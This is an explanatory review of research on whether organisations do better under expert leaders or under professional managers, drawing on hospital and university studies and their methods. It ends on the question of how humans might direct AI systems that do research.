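# Do expert leaders outperform generalist managers of specialists? The evidence and its bearing on directing AI researchers

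## The question and the ways of testing it

Hospitals, universities and research laboratories employ specialists whose work few outsiders can judge. Since the 1960s, researchers in management, economics and health policy have asked whether such organisations do better under a leader who once excelled at the specialised work or under one whose training and career were in management. The question now also applies to AI systems, because some of them do research and may be better at it than the people who direct them.

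Suppose a large hospital needs a chief executive and has two candidates. One is a surgeon who has operated for twenty-five years, published widely and run a department, but has never studied finance. The other has a master's degree in health administration and has managed two smaller hospitals, but has never treated a patient. The surgeon's supporters expect good judgement about which doctors to hire and which treatments to fund, and think medical staff will respect the surgeon's authority. The manager's supporters point to experience with budgets, contracts and disputes between departments, and worry that a surgeon will favour surgery.

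### What counts as an expert leader

An expert leader, like the surgeon, has been an accomplished practitioner of the organisation's core work, meaning the specialised activity it exists to do, such as research or treating patients. A professional manager, like the second candidate, has trained and worked in management, not in the core work. Many real candidates fall between the two. A hybrid leader is a practitioner who also has formal management training, such as a doctor with a management degree. Researchers who count every doctor as an expert include these hybrids, so part of any advantage they find for doctors may come from the management degree.

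*A Theory of Expert Leadership* (Goodall, 2012) presents the most developed argument for experts, summarized as EL = f(IK, IE, LC). Expert leadership (EL) depends on inherent knowledge (IK), which combines technical knowledge of the core work with high ability at it; industry experience (IE); and leadership capabilities (LC), which include management skill. Goodall does not specify the form of f, so the formula does not settle how far strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. Goodall also proposes, more boldly, that for the best results the leader should be at least as good at the core work as the best people who do it.

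A trained manager does not meet that standard even after a lifetime in hospitals. Goodall classes hospital managers as peripheral workers because the core work of a hospital is medicine, but grants that they may know a great deal about health administration, finance and policy. Researchers who compare doctors with managers are therefore seldom comparing an expert with a complete outsider.

Researchers also measure "expertise" in several ways. One is eminence in the core work, meaning how good the leader was at it compared with others in the field, which is usually measured by citations or prizes. Another is membership of the profession, which is shown by credentials such as a medical degree. A doctor who left practice at thirty for an office job has the credential but no eminence. Under Goodall's theory, people who gave up the core work early are non-experts, but in the hospital data Goodall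 collected, anyone with medical training counts as a physician-leader.

The expertise gap is how much more people know about their own work than their leader does. A leader's eminence or credentials do not measure it. A famous surgeon who runs a general hospital has almost no gap with the other surgeons but a wide one with the psychiatrists. A chemist who becomes president of a university knows less history than anyone in the history department. Even the most eminent leader of a large and varied organisation mostly directs people who know more about their own work than the leader does.

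The level of the post matters too. The direct supervisor of a research group reads drafts, hears about failed experiments and helps to choose the next one. A chief executive influences the same work indirectly, through budgets, senior appointments and priorities. Griffiths, Bett and Bailey (1983), in the report that brought general managers into Britain's National Health Service (NHS), argued that management skill should count for more in appointments to posts further from direct patient care, and that close to the patient doctors were "the natural managers". If they were right, a finding about laboratory supervisors does not automatically apply to university presidents, or vice versa.

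### From doctors to managers

The question has mainly been tested in hospitals because their leadership has changed so much. Gunderman and Kanter's *Perspective* (2009) describes a steady decline in the share of US hospitals run by physicians, to a level at or near the lowest ever. MDedge's *Who Should Run Our Hospitals?* gives their figures: physicians ran 35% of hospitals in 1935 and 4% of about 6,500 by 2009. *Do Hospitals Led by Physician CEOS Have Better Leapfrog Scores?* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2021) found that physicians ran 139 of 1,926 hospitals (7%) in 2016 data. This does not establish a recovery, because the sample included only hospitals with a published safety grade, which were larger than the rest.

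Doctors ran only about a third of hospitals even in 1935, although the decline in their share is often described as managers taking over from doctors. According to *Health Professions*, Becker Medical Library's history of the occupation, most American hospitals between 1915 and 1945 were small, and their superintendents often came from nursing, social work or religious administration. Universities introduced graduate degrees in hospital administration in the 1940s and 1950s. Hospitals were growing into large medical centres, and private insurance, government regulation, Medicare and Medicaid made their finances harder to manage. Professional managers thus displaced nurses as well as doctors while hospitals themselves were changing, so the long fall in the doctors' share cannot, on its own, show whether patients gained or lost by it.

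In Britain the government made the change. From 1974 teams of doctors, nurses, administrators and finance officers had run the local tiers of the NHS by consensus, and each member held a veto. In 1983 the minister responsible, Norman Fowler, asked for advice from a small group of businessmen led by Roy Griffiths, deputy chairman and managing director of the supermarket company Sainsbury's (Hansard, 1983). Griffiths and colleagues could find no one clearly in charge at any level. They recommended general management, which they defined as "the responsibility drawn together in one person" for planning, carrying out plans and controlling performance. Every health authority and hospital unit was to have a general manager, "regardless of discipline".

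That phrase left the posts open to doctors, and Griffiths hoped that doctors would take them, but few did. In *Searching for the People in Charge*, a history of the inquiry, Gorsky (2013) reports that about two-thirds of the posts went to people who were already NHS administrators, about 15% to clinicians, 12% to outsiders and 10% to nurses. Former military officers were prominent among the outsiders, partly because public salaries were too low to attract people from business.

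Gorsky also gathered the later views of politicians, officials, doctors and managers who had taken part, and concluded from them that some technical knowledge had been essential to running the NHS. These views are recollections, not measurements of performance. One of the successes in Gorsky's account is Guy's Hospital in London, where a clinician chaired the board and doctors, nurses and business managers ran the departments together. The hospital cut its running costs by 15% while maintaining its level of care, but it had been facing a financial crisis, which might have forced savings under any leadership.

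The question is harder for AI researchers, meaning AI systems that design, run and interpret research with little human help. A hospital board that wants an expert leader can appoint a surgeon, but if an AI system is better at research than every available person, no one appointed to direct it will match its expertise. Taken literally, Goodall's proposition about matching the best workers would then imply that human direction lowers the quality of the results. The view of Griffiths and colleagues leaves more room for human direction, at least by people who set goals and budgets at some distance from the work. But both views are based on people leading people, mostly in organisations where the leaders differed in the degree or kind of their expertise and few came from outside the field.

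### Separating the leader from the organisation

Researchers have to work with the appointments that hospital boards choose to make, because nobody assigns chief executives to hospitals at random. This can make surgeons look like better leaders than managers even when they aren't. Suppose that five rich hospitals score 80 on a scale of quality, five poor ones score 60, and the chief executive makes no difference to either score. Eminent surgeons prefer rich hospitals, so surgeons run four of the rich hospitals and one of the poor ones, and managers run the rest. The surgeons' hospitals average (4 × 80 + 60) / 5 = 76 points, and the managers' hospitals average 64. The 12-point gap arises only because surgeons run more of the rich hospitals.

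This is a selection effect, a difference in results that arises because certain leaders choose certain organisations or are chosen by them. When good results attract eminent leaders, economists call it reverse causality. Goodall warned that selection could affect her own comparison of highly ranked US hospitals, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), because top hospitals may seek out doctors and doctors may seek out top hospitals. See and colleagues' data show this kind of sorting, with 37% of physician chief executives running hospitals with 400 beds or more, compared with 17% of other chief executives.

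Researchers can control for bed numbers by comparing hospitals of similar size. In the invented example, the false advantage disappears when one compares rich hospitals only with other rich ones. It is harder to control for factors that nobody recorded, such as reputation, donor loyalty or staff morale. Three research designs partly address this problem.

A lagged panel follows the same organisations over several years and relates the leader at one date to the results some years later. Goodall used lags in this way to study the presidents of research universities. The design shows which came first, since results in 2020 cannot have caused an appointment made in 2010. But rich hospitals that scored 80 in 2010 will probably score 80 in 2020, and the surgeons who ran them at the start will still look 12 points better. The researcher therefore also has to account for each hospital's earlier score,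 or study how much the score changed. In the example, the surgeons' advantage then correctly drops to zero. The comparison can still mislead if a hospital was already set to improve. For instance, a large gift may first attract an eminent surgeon and then, five years later, improve the results by paying for new equipment.

Another method is to follow leaders who move between organisations. If a surgeon moves from running a hospital that scores 80 for quality to running one that scores 60, and neither score changes, the first hospital's quality evidently did not depend on the surgeon. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, applied this reasoning to about 500 top executives who had each worked in at least two large US companies. They adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the effects of particular years and measurable changes such as company size, then tested whether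 the remaining variation followed executives from one company to the next. It did for many decisions, including those on acquisitions and dividends, and return on assets also varied with the executive in charge.

Bertrand and Schoar then tested whether the companies had begun to change before the executive arrived. They repeated the analysis as if each executive had joined the second company three years before the actual date, and the pattern almost disappeared. This makes it less likely that boards had started the changes and then hired someone to suit them. Bertrand and Schoar still did not present their estimates as causal, because companies do not choose executives at random.

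The same approach gave a different answer in English hospitals. *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, by Janke, Propper and Sadun, found little evidence that top directors affected hospital performance. In their summary for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, they explain that chief executives who had improved finances, waiting lists or clinical results at one hospital did not reliably do so at the next. They found few signs that the best chief executives had moved to the most difficult hospitals, which would have hidden their talent. Short tenures may partly explain the result, since the average chief executive stayed in a post for less than four years and those who stayed longer seemed to change more.

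Studies of movers can show that it matters who is in charge, but on their own they can't show that expertise is the reason. To learn about expertise, researchers also have to compare the estimated effects of doctors with those of managers, and the two groups may differ in age, ambition and many other ways besides training.

The third design is a before-and-after comparison with a control group. For example, a new rule might change how some hospitals choose their chief executives. Suppose quality in those hospitals rises from 60 to 66 over five years. In hospitals not covered by the rule, it rises from 62 to 65, perhaps because treatments improved everywhere. The estimated effect of the rule is the first rise minus the second, or 6 − 3 = 3 points. This assumes that without the rule both groups would have improved by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check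 whether quality changed by similar amounts in both groups before the rule took effect.

A change of leader that follows a bad year breaks the assumption. Performance would have moved closer to normal the next year anyway, but the new chief executive gets the credit. Researchers therefore value natural experiments, in which the leader changes because of a rule or reform rather than the organisation's performance. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) uses a Chilean reform of this kind, which also raised chief executives' pay. An estimate from such a reform includes the effects of everything the reform changed, and the leaders' training may be only one part of that. The Griffiths reform is even harder to use. It applied to the whole English service, which left no unreformed hospitals in England for comparison, and it replaced committees with single managers while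 also opening the posts to every profession.

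## Universities and departments led by highly cited scholars

Academics leave a public record of citations, the references other authors make to their work, so it is fairly easy to measure how eminent university leaders were as researchers. Citations measure eminence in the core work, but not management skill or the expertise gap. Since 2006 Goodall has used them to study whether better researchers make better university leaders.

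Goodall (2006), in *Should top universities be led by top researchers and are they?*, studied the presidents of the top 100 universities in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's 2004 world ranking and found that higher-ranked universities tended to have more highly cited presidents. Goodall reasoned that the best universities have the widest choice of candidates, so if they choose eminent researchers, eminent researchers may well make better presidents. But the correlation could equally be a selection effect, since famous universities and famous scholars may seek each other out. Dennison (2010), a former university president, points out in *Socrates in the Boardroom*, a review of Goodall's book of that title, that the correlation held among the 51 American universities but not among the other 49.

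### British universities from 1992 to 2001

A better test follows universities over time. Britain suited such a test because the government regularly graded the research of university departments to decide how to distribute research funding. In the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), panels of academics graded departments on a scale from 1 to 5*. Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, followed 55 long-established universities through the exercises of 1992, 1996 and 2001. She counted each university's departments with top grades, which panels gave to research of international excellence, and gathered data on 157 vice-chancellors (chief executives) who had led these universities over roughly twenty years.

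Raw citation counts would have favoured scientists, who publish more papers and cite one another more often than historians do. Goodall therefore divided each leader's lifetime citations by a threshold for highly cited researchers in the same field. The threshold was 648 citations in chemistry, 169 in economics and 35 in the humanities, so a chemist with 6,480 citations, an economist with 1,690 and a historian with 350 all score 10. The humanities threshold is the least reliable, because the company that published the others had none for the humanities, and Goodall estimated one from the number of references the company indexed each week.

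The average score in 1992 was 5.15, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores vary, was 7.47. The SD is larger than the average because a few leaders had very high scores and many had low ones.

Goodall then compared the scores of the leaders in office in the early 1990s with the change in top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001. The line that best fitted the 55 universities was:

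gain in top-rated departments = 2.56 + 0.24 × leader's score

The predicted gain is about 3.8 top-rated departments for a university whose leader has a score of 5, close to the average, and 6.2 for one whose leader has a score of 15. That difference of about 2.4 departments is large, since the universities averaged 5.8 top-rated departments in 1992 and 9.6 in 2001. But ten points is also a large difference between two leaders, about 1.3 standard deviations.

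The coefficient of 0.24 had a t-statistic of 3.27, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually treat values above about 2 as unlikely to arise by chance. Given the uncertainty, ten extra points could plausibly go with anywhere from one to four more departments. When Goodall adjusted for the university's income and the leader's age and broad discipline, the coefficient fell only slightly, to 0.22. Leaders' scores alone accounted for 16% of the variation in gains, so other factors accounted for most of the differences in how much universities improved.

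The strength of the link depended on the period. The table gives Goodall's estimates before those adjustments, along with the average gain per university.

| Period | Leader's score taken from | Coefficient | t-statistic | Predicted by ten extra points | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 1992 | 0.13 | 3.43 | 1.3 departments | 0.3 departments |
| 1996–2001 | 1996 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 0.8 departments | 3.5 departments |
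| 1992–2001 | average of 1990–1994 | 0.24 | 3.27 | 2.4 departments | 3.8 departments |

For 1996 to 2001, Goodall found no statistically significant link, and the coefficient dropped to 0.04 after the adjustments. Yet nearly all the growth in top grades happened in those years. Goodall suggests that a leader probably needs more than four or five years to change a university. That explanation fits the nine-year result but not the clear result for 1992 to 1996, the shortest of the three periods.

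The difference between the two shorter periods may be noise. With only 55 universities, the later estimate is so imprecise that the true coefficient could easily have been 0.13 in both. Grading also seems to have become more generous. About a third of these universities' submissions received some form of grade 5 in 1996, and 55% did in 2001. Goodall therefore counted only the highest of those grades, but even that grade may have meant less by 2001.

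### Did eminent leaders cause the improvement?

Goodall's lagged design shows that the leaders came before the results. She also checked whether the universities that improved most had started with the most room to improve. Adding the number of top-rated departments in 1992 to the calculation did not change the statistical significance of the leader's score.

Dennison finds this unconvincing because the universities that gained most were all from the second tier, below the oldest and richest. He would have preferred to see the proportion of departments with top grades. He has a point, because two universities with the same number of top-rated departments can have very different room to improve. A small university with six out of eight can gain only two more, while a large one with six out of forty can gain 34.

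Goodall also tested for reverse causality. If success attracts eminent leaders, the universities with the most top-rated departments in 1992 should have had the most cited leaders in 2001. Goodall found no clear sign of this (coefficient 0.035, t = 0.80), but the test was weak because the 2001 scores included an outlier that could hide a real pattern. This was the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who then ran the London School of Economics. Judging from the published averages, he scored about 156, while the other leaders averaged 4.4. Goodall states that leaving Giddens out does not change the paper's conclusions, but gives no separate figure for this test without him.

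The check also tests only one form of reverse causality, in which universities that were already good attracted eminent leaders. Universities that were already improving may have attracted them too. Testing this would require data on how the universities were changing before 1992. The government had graded research since 1986, but Goodall's comparison starts in 1992.

The most informative test would compare the same university's performance under its more and less eminent leaders. Goodall acknowledges that she could not do this properly with nine years of results. More data might make it possible, because British universities seem to alternate between stronger and weaker scholars. According to Dennison, Goodall's book reports that 36 of 47 universities replaced a stronger scholar with a weaker one and then returned to a stronger one, or the reverse. Dennison asks why the weaker scholars did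 no visible damage. Part of the answer may be that grades were rising nearly everywhere, so a university under a weaker scholar would have improved slowly rather than declined. Still, if eminence matters as much as Goodall's estimate suggests, these switches should have affected results noticeably, and nobody has shown that they did.

Dennison's main complaint is that Goodall left out management. All 400 leaders she studied had held administrative posts before the top job, and Dennison suspects that this experience helps a university more than research distinction does. That may be true, but experience that all the leaders shared cannot explain why some of their universities improved more than others. Management could explain the difference only if the more cited leaders were also better or more experienced managers. They might have been, for example if universities gave their best researchers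 large laboratories to run early on. Goodall did not measure management skill, so her data cannot show whether it explains the difference.

### Chairs of economics departments

Vice-chancellors are far removed from research, but Foss (2010), in *Top Scholar Presidents and University Performance*, a comment on Goodall's work, suggested that university heads may affect research partly by picking good department heads. In American universities, department heads, or chairs, hire staff and manage the department's daily business. A chair works in the same discipline as the rest of the department, so citations are a better measure of the expertise gap between leader and staff for a chair than for a chemist who runs a whole university.

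Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2017), in *Do Economics Departments Improve After They Appoint a Top Scholar as Chairperson?*, studied 169 chairs of 58 American economics departments between 1995 and 2010. They measured a department's output by its share of the articles that US economics departments published in 11 selective journals, giving more weight to longer articles and more influential journals and dividing the credit among co-authors. The average share was about 1.5%. They compared the department's share in the year a chair started with its share in each later year, using three-year averages to smooth out good and bad years. They measured a chair's eminence by the number of citations to the chair's five most cited articles from before the appointment. The average was about 3,500 citations, with a standard deviation of about 5,000.

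Departments with more cited chairs went on to gain more. In the simplest of the four versions of the analysis, the part of the change that goes with the chair's citations is:

0.0687c − 0.00232c²

Here c is the number of citations in thousands, and the result is in percentage points of the national share. The formula predicts a share 0.29 points higher for a department whose chair has 5,000 citations than for one whose chair has none. The next 5,000 citations add 0.17 points, and the 5,000 after that only 0.05. The curve peaks at about 14,800 citations, then turns down. Only 11 of the 169 chairs were beyond that point, so the downturn could be an artifact of the formula, but the flattening is better supported. Goodall and colleagues suggest that very eminent chairs may lose more by giving up their own research, or that leadership has diminishing returns.

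Goodall and colleagues emphasise that one SD more citations goes with about half an SD more improvement. This compares a chair who has 5,000 citations with one who has none, where the curve is steepest. The predicted gain is smaller for a department choosing between an average chair and one with 5,000 more citations, at 0.3 to 0.4 SDs (0.20 to 0.27 percentage points) across the four versions. For a department with an average share, this would still mean about 15% more output in the top journals.

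The same curve gives some idea of how departments do when the chair is less distinguished than many of the staff. It predicts that a department whose chair has almost no citations will have a share of the national total 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points lower than one with an average chair. That is a real but limited loss for a department with a 1.5% share.

The chair's number of publications predicted nothing once Goodall and colleagues had accounted for citations. An earlier version of the study, Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2014), *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, said more strongly that the publication record had "no predictive power". The analysis does not quite show that, because researchers who publish a lot in good journals usually collect many citations too, and the test measures only whether publications add anything beyond those citations. It does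 suggest that having many rarely cited papers is a poor qualification for being chair.

The peak of the curve also rose, from about 9,100 citations in the 2014 version to 14,800 in the published one. This is probably because the earlier figures used citations up to 2012 and the published ones used citations up to 2016. By then the average chair's total had grown by almost two-thirds, about the same proportion as the peak.

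Both counts took place after the period under study. Goodall and colleagues argue that this matters little, and that a later count may even be a better guide to a researcher's true ability. But by then, people could have been paying more attention to a chair's old papers because the department had become more prominent.

The published version also adjusts for the eminence of the previous chair and the department's average growth rate over the whole fifteen years. The previous chair's eminence also predicted improvement, perhaps because a good chair's influence outlasts the appointment or because departments that regularly choose eminent chairs have other advantages. Goodall and colleagues included the growth rate in case eminent researchers prefer to lead departments that are already improving. The link between the chair's citations and the department's improvement remained after both adjustments.

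The adjustment for growth is strict, because it may remove some of the improvement that the chairs themselves produced. But it cannot show whether a department began to improve before or after the new chair took over. Bertrand and Schoar's check on company executives, which moved each appointment date back three years, would be more informative.

Timing is a further problem. Chairs in the sample had typically served only about three years when Goodall and colleagues observed them, and Goodall had noted in 2006 that economics articles could take up to two years to appear after a journal accepted them. Many of the articles published in a new chair's first years must therefore have been written, and some accepted, before the chair could have influenced them. New recruits may have brought papers with them, which would have let the chair affect output sooner, but some of the early improvement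 probably had nothing to do with the chair.

Two other explanations look less likely. Goodall and colleagues tested whether eminent chairs raised the figures merely by writing more articles themselves, and found no effect. Hiring a star from another university can attract other good researchers whether or not the star is in charge, but this cannot explain most of the result, because the average chair in the sample had already worked at the university for more than fourteen years.

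The way departments pick their chairs may also reduce the selection effect. Many academics do not want the job, and some departments rotate it or give it to whoever is senior enough, so the choice there depends less on how well the department is doing. A comparison limited to departments with a strict rotation would come closer to a natural experiment, but Goodall and colleagues did not separate them from the rest. They ask readers not to interpret the results as definitively causal.

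They also studied only economics. Goodall told Times Higher Education, in *Productive head drives others to raise their game*, that others would have to check whether the result held in other disciplines, but she was confident that it would. It might not, because economists often work alone or in small groups, whereas the head of a biology department may have to find space, equipment and technicians for dozens of laboratories, and an eminent scientist may have no particular advantage in doing that.

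### Management practices

How well a department is managed may matter, as well as who manages it. For *Herding Cats?*, McCormack, Propper and Smith (2014) interviewed 248 heads of business, computer science, psychology and English departments at 112 British universities. They used a method that Bloom and Van Reenen developed for companies, in which interviewers ask how an organisation is run and score the answers. Departments with higher scores did better at both research and teaching, even after McCormack and colleagues allowed for resources and past performance. Practices for recruiting, keeping and promoting staff had the strongest links to performance.

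Practices in the department mattered more than those of the university's central personnel office. Warren notes in *Management and Performance in Higher Education* that practices differed much more between departments of the same university than between units of a typical company. Even an eminent vice-chancellor may therefore have limited control over the practices that matter most.

Heads of department in British universities are normally academics, so McCormack and colleagues were mostly comparing academics who managed well with academics who managed badly. Their results suggest that management skill is useful in someone who already belongs to the discipline, but they don't support appointing professional managers from outside it.

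It is also unclear whether good management and eminence are separate advantages. Highly cited heads might get better results because they are better at hiring and promoting people. If so, the effect of citations would shrink in a study that controlled for management. If eminence helped in some other way, such as by attracting applicants, the effect would remain. Goodall and colleagues had no management scores, and McCormack and colleagues did not set out to measure heads' citations, so neither group could test this.

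Like Goodall's results, these are correlations. A successful department can attract more applicants, choose among them carefully and afford to reward its best staff, all of which would improve its score. Controlling for past performance reduces but does not remove this problem, because something else, such as a new dean, may change a department's practices and separately improve its research.

### A study that found little effect of leaders

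Breakwell and Tytherleigh (2010), in *University leaders and university performance in the United Kingdom*, measured performance more broadly and attributed less of it to leaders. They studied 147 vice-chancellors who held office at some point between 1999 and 2004, including 58 at newer universities, most of them former polytechnics with less of a research tradition. They compared each university's income, research grades, teaching quality, entrants' qualifications and degree completion rates with its leader's age, sex, academic background and previous employment. They also examined whether results shifted after any of the 93 changes of leader.

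They found limited evidence that the characteristics of leaders mattered. Most of the variation in performance came from factors other than leadership. This is compatible with Goodall's result, because her own estimate left 84% of the variation in gains unexplained. Ten points on her scale would still be valuable to a university, even if history, money and location mattered more.

Breakwell and Tytherleigh did not use citations either. Their closest measure of eminence was whether a vice-chancellor held a fellowship of any kind, which about a third did. This puts a world-famous physicist in the same group as many respectable but ordinary researchers. Their data also covered only a few years, so they would have had trouble seeing the effect if Goodall is right that leaders take most of a decade to change a university.

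They had also anticipated that any statistical method would have little variation to work with, because British vice-chancellors were mostly white men in their fifties who had spent their careers in universities.

### Leaders from outside academia

This similarity also limits what Goodall's work can show about professional managers. Only two of the 55 universities in her British study had a leader from outside academia in the 1980s, two in the 1990s and four in the early 2000s. Dennison gives the total as 9 of the 157 vice-chancellors. Among the presidents of the world's top 100 universities, two had spent most of their careers outside research, and both had doctorates. The economics study included no outsiders. Even the least cited chair had 58 citations, and every chair had held a doctorate for at least nine years.

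In practice, Goodall and colleagues compared highly cited academics with less cited ones. A vice-chancellor with few citations has usually completed a doctorate, taught students and sat on hiring committees. Someone who has run a hospital or a government department may have done none of that, but may know more about finance or about closing a failing unit. The low end of Goodall's line reflects academics whose research attracted little notice, so extending it to a score of zero would not give a reliable forecast for such a person. Nobody knows whether an experienced manager would do better or worse than those academics.

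A more recent study of British universities looks at outsiders directly, and its results favour them. In *Who leads our universities?*, Harrison and Freeman (2025) examined the careers of 153 vice-chancellors in office in February 2025, eight of whom had come straight from jobs outside higher education. They compared each university's position in two national league tables in the year its leader took over with its latest position. They also calculated a weighted version of this change, which gave more credit for a rise near the top of the table.

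Universities with leaders from outside the sector moved up by 5 to 10 places on average in the *Guardian*'s table, depending on the weighting, more than any other group. In the *Complete University Guide*, which takes more account of research, they moved up by about one place. This was the largest rise of any group with weighting, but without it, universities led by former pro-vice-chancellors, who are senior academic managers, rose more. Universities led by former deputy vice-chancellors, the most common background, tended to keep their place or fall slightly.

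Eight people are too few to support a general conclusion, and the averages cover even fewer, because Harrison and Freeman left out anyone who had started since 2024. One university that climbed thirty places could account for most of the *Guardian* result. Internal candidates did better in one table and external candidates in the other, which suggests that much of the movement was noise.

Selection could affect these results too. Harrison and Freeman suggest that struggling universities may be more willing to risk appointing an outsider, and a university near the bottom of a league table has more room to rise. They call the analysis exploratory but still recommend that universities consider a wider range of candidates. Harrison works for GatenbySanderson, a firm that recruits senior leaders.

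Harrison and Freeman classified leaders by their most recent job, so at least one of these eight had worked in academia. Larry Kramer counts as an outsider because he came to the London School of Economics from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, but he had earlier been a law professor and the dean of Stanford Law School.

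## Hospitals led by doctors and hospitals led by managers

Experts are easier to compare with professional managers in hospitals than in universities, because most American hospitals have a chief executive who has never practised medicine. But researchers record only whether the chief executive has a medical degree, which is a cruder measure of expertise than citations. They usually count nurses as non-doctors, even after decades of treating patients.

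### The top-ranked American hospitals

Goodall made the first such comparison in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, using the 2009 *US News & World Report* hospital rankings. She looked up who ran the top 100 hospitals in each of three fields: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of the digestive ones and 37 of the heart ones. On the magazine's 100-point scale, hospitals run by doctors scored higher than the others by an average of 8.0 points in cancer, 9.2 in digestive disorders and 9.1 in heart care. These gaps are about two-thirds of a standard deviation and would very rarely arise by chance.

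MDedge's *Study: Top-Notch Hospitals Often Have Docs at Top* reported that hospitals led by doctors scored more than 25% higher than those led by managers. Goodall's averages imply a larger difference. In cancer, hospitals led by doctors averaged 31.6 points, 34% more than the 23.6 averaged by those led by managers. The difference was 49% for digestive disorders and 40% for heart care. Dividing the cancer gap by the doctors' average instead of the managers' gives 25%.

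A few very high scores raised the average for doctor-led hospitals. The standard deviation of the cancer scores was 16.3 among doctor-led hospitals and 4.2 among manager-led ones, and 18 of the 51 doctor-led hospitals were in the lower half of the list. Goodall therefore repeated the analysis with ranks instead of scores, which limits the influence of extreme values. The link between having a doctor in charge and placing higher remained, as it did when she left out hospitals that appeared on more than one of the three lists. The magazine's Honor Roll named 21 hospitals that did well in at least six specialties, and doctors ran 16 of them.

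Goodall treated the best hospitals' choice of leaders as informative, as she had with universities, but she did not claim to have shown that doctors run hospitals better. She said in *Study Finds Best US Hospitals Are Run by Physicians* (2011) that "snap-shot results for a single point in time" could not prove that.

The ranking also calls for caution because about a third of each score came from reputation. In each of three years, the compilers asked 200 specialists in the field to name up to five hospitals that were best for serious or difficult cases. Resources such as nurses and technology made up 30% of the score, and most of the rest depended on how many patients died within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how ill they had been. A famous research hospital may receive nominations for work it did decades ago, and its fame may also help it recruit an eminent doctor as chief executive.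 Reputation alone could account for a gap of eight or nine points. Goodall did not report the parts of the score separately, so her figures do not show whether patients were more likely to survive in hospitals led by doctors.

Some of the data may also predate the chief executives' appointments. The death rates came from 2005 to 2007, so a doctor who took over in 2008 would have received credit for a predecessor's results. Goodall did not know how long each chief executive had held the post, and suggested that later researchers include tenure.

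She also compared only hospitals in the top 100, out of 1,859 that qualified for the ranking in at least one specialty. This can create an advantage that does not exist among hospitals in general. Suppose doctors run ten hospitals, five scoring 50 and five scoring 10, while managers run ten that all score 30. Both groups average 30. A researcher who looks only at hospitals scoring above 20 will miss the doctors' five low-scoring hospitals and conclude that doctors are ahead by 20 points. Finding out whether something like this happened requires looking at ordinary hospitals too.

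### Larger samples and other measures

Later researchers who used the same magazine's rankings mostly agreed with Goodall. Tasi, Keswani and Bozic (2017), in *Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?*, examined the 115 largest US hospitals. Those in systems run by doctors had higher ratings across all specialties and filled more of their beds, but did not differ from the others in revenue or profit margins. *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors* covers 546 institutions in the 2022–2023 rankings, 118 of them run by doctors. An institution run by a doctor had 1.59 times the odds of a higher rank. Doctor-led institutions were concentrated in the top quarter of the ranking, with no clear pattern in the other three.

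Studies with other measures of quality have been less favourable to doctors. The non-profit Leapfrog Group grades American hospitals from A to F for patient safety. See and colleagues (2021) found no association between a hospital's grade and its chief executive's training, whether or not they adjusted for size and region. In *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact*, Razick, Monroe and colleagues (2024) studied 172 academic hospitals, which are much more often led by doctors than other hospitals are. Doctors ran 39% of these hospitals and 40% of those with an A.

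*Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals*, by See, Shreve and colleagues (2022), added patients' opinions. Among the chief executives of 6,162 hospitals, 383 (6%) were doctors. National patient survey ratings were available for 1,759 of the hospitals, including 131 led by doctors. For patients' willingness to recommend them, 45% of the doctor-led hospitals received four or five stars, compared with 34% of the others. The odds of a higher rating were 1.70 times as great for doctor-led hospitals.

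Part of this advantage came from the kinds of hospital doctors run. In this sample, doctors ran 28% of the major teaching hospitals but 6% of the rest, and 9% of the private not-for-profit hospitals but 2% of the for-profit ones. Patients tended to give better recommendations to teaching hospitals and not-for-profit hospitals, whoever ran them. When See and colleagues adjusted for teaching status, ownership, size and region, the odds ratio fell from 1.70 to 1.38 and was no longer statistically significant. The doctors' hospitals also had no significant advantage in the survey's summary rating (0.97) or in the spring and autumn safety grades (1.03 and 1.23).

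Differences in teaching status and ownership could also explain part of Goodall's result, since the only hospital characteristic of this kind she checked was the number of beds. There is little sign, though, that she missed a large group of failing doctor-led hospitals. In See and colleagues' autumn 2019 data, 10% of doctor-led hospitals had a safety grade of D or F, compared with 7% of the others, but fewer of the doctor-led hospitals got only one or two stars for patients' willingness to recommend them.

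### Why the studies disagree

The American results depend heavily on how researchers measured quality. Massey, O'Quin and Shamieh also used the magazine's rankings in a study, included in the table, that they presented at the 2024 meeting of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS).

| Study | Hospitals | Measure of quality | Hospitals with a doctor in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* | Top 100 in each of three specialties | *US News* score | 8 to 9 points higher |
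| Tasi and colleagues | 115 largest | *US News* ratings | Higher |
| *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors* | 546 in the rankings | *US News* rank | Higher |
| Massey and colleagues (AAOS) | Top 200 for orthopaedics | *US News* score | 53.9 points, against 50.0 |
| See and colleagues, 2021 | 1,926 | Safety grade | No association |
| See and colleagues, 2022 | 1,759 and 1,824 | Patients' ratings and safety grade | No significant difference after adjustment |
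| Razick and colleagues | 172 academic | Safety grade | Similar |

All four studies that used the *US News* rankings found that hospitals led by doctors did better, but none of the three that used safety grades found this. Massey and colleagues' results suggest why. The doctors' hospitals had higher overall scores and did better on back surgery and patient experience, but they did not differ from the other hospitals in 30-day survival, readmissions, or the scores for hip fractures and for hip and knee replacements. Part of their advantage in overall score must therefore have come from its other components.

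Even when studies measure medical results directly, the findings can be mixed. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance revisited* (Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann, 2020) compared 370 German hospitals, adjusting for size, ownership, local competition and the chief executive's time in the post. In hospitals led by doctors, fewer pneumonia patients died in hospital and patients were more satisfied. In hospitals led by managers with business or economics degrees, hip and knee operations had better outcomes and finances were somewhat stronger. Planned operations may benefit more from good scheduling and standard routines, which a manager can organise without medical training, but the study did not test that explanation. It also examined many outcomes, so one or two of the differences may be due to chance.

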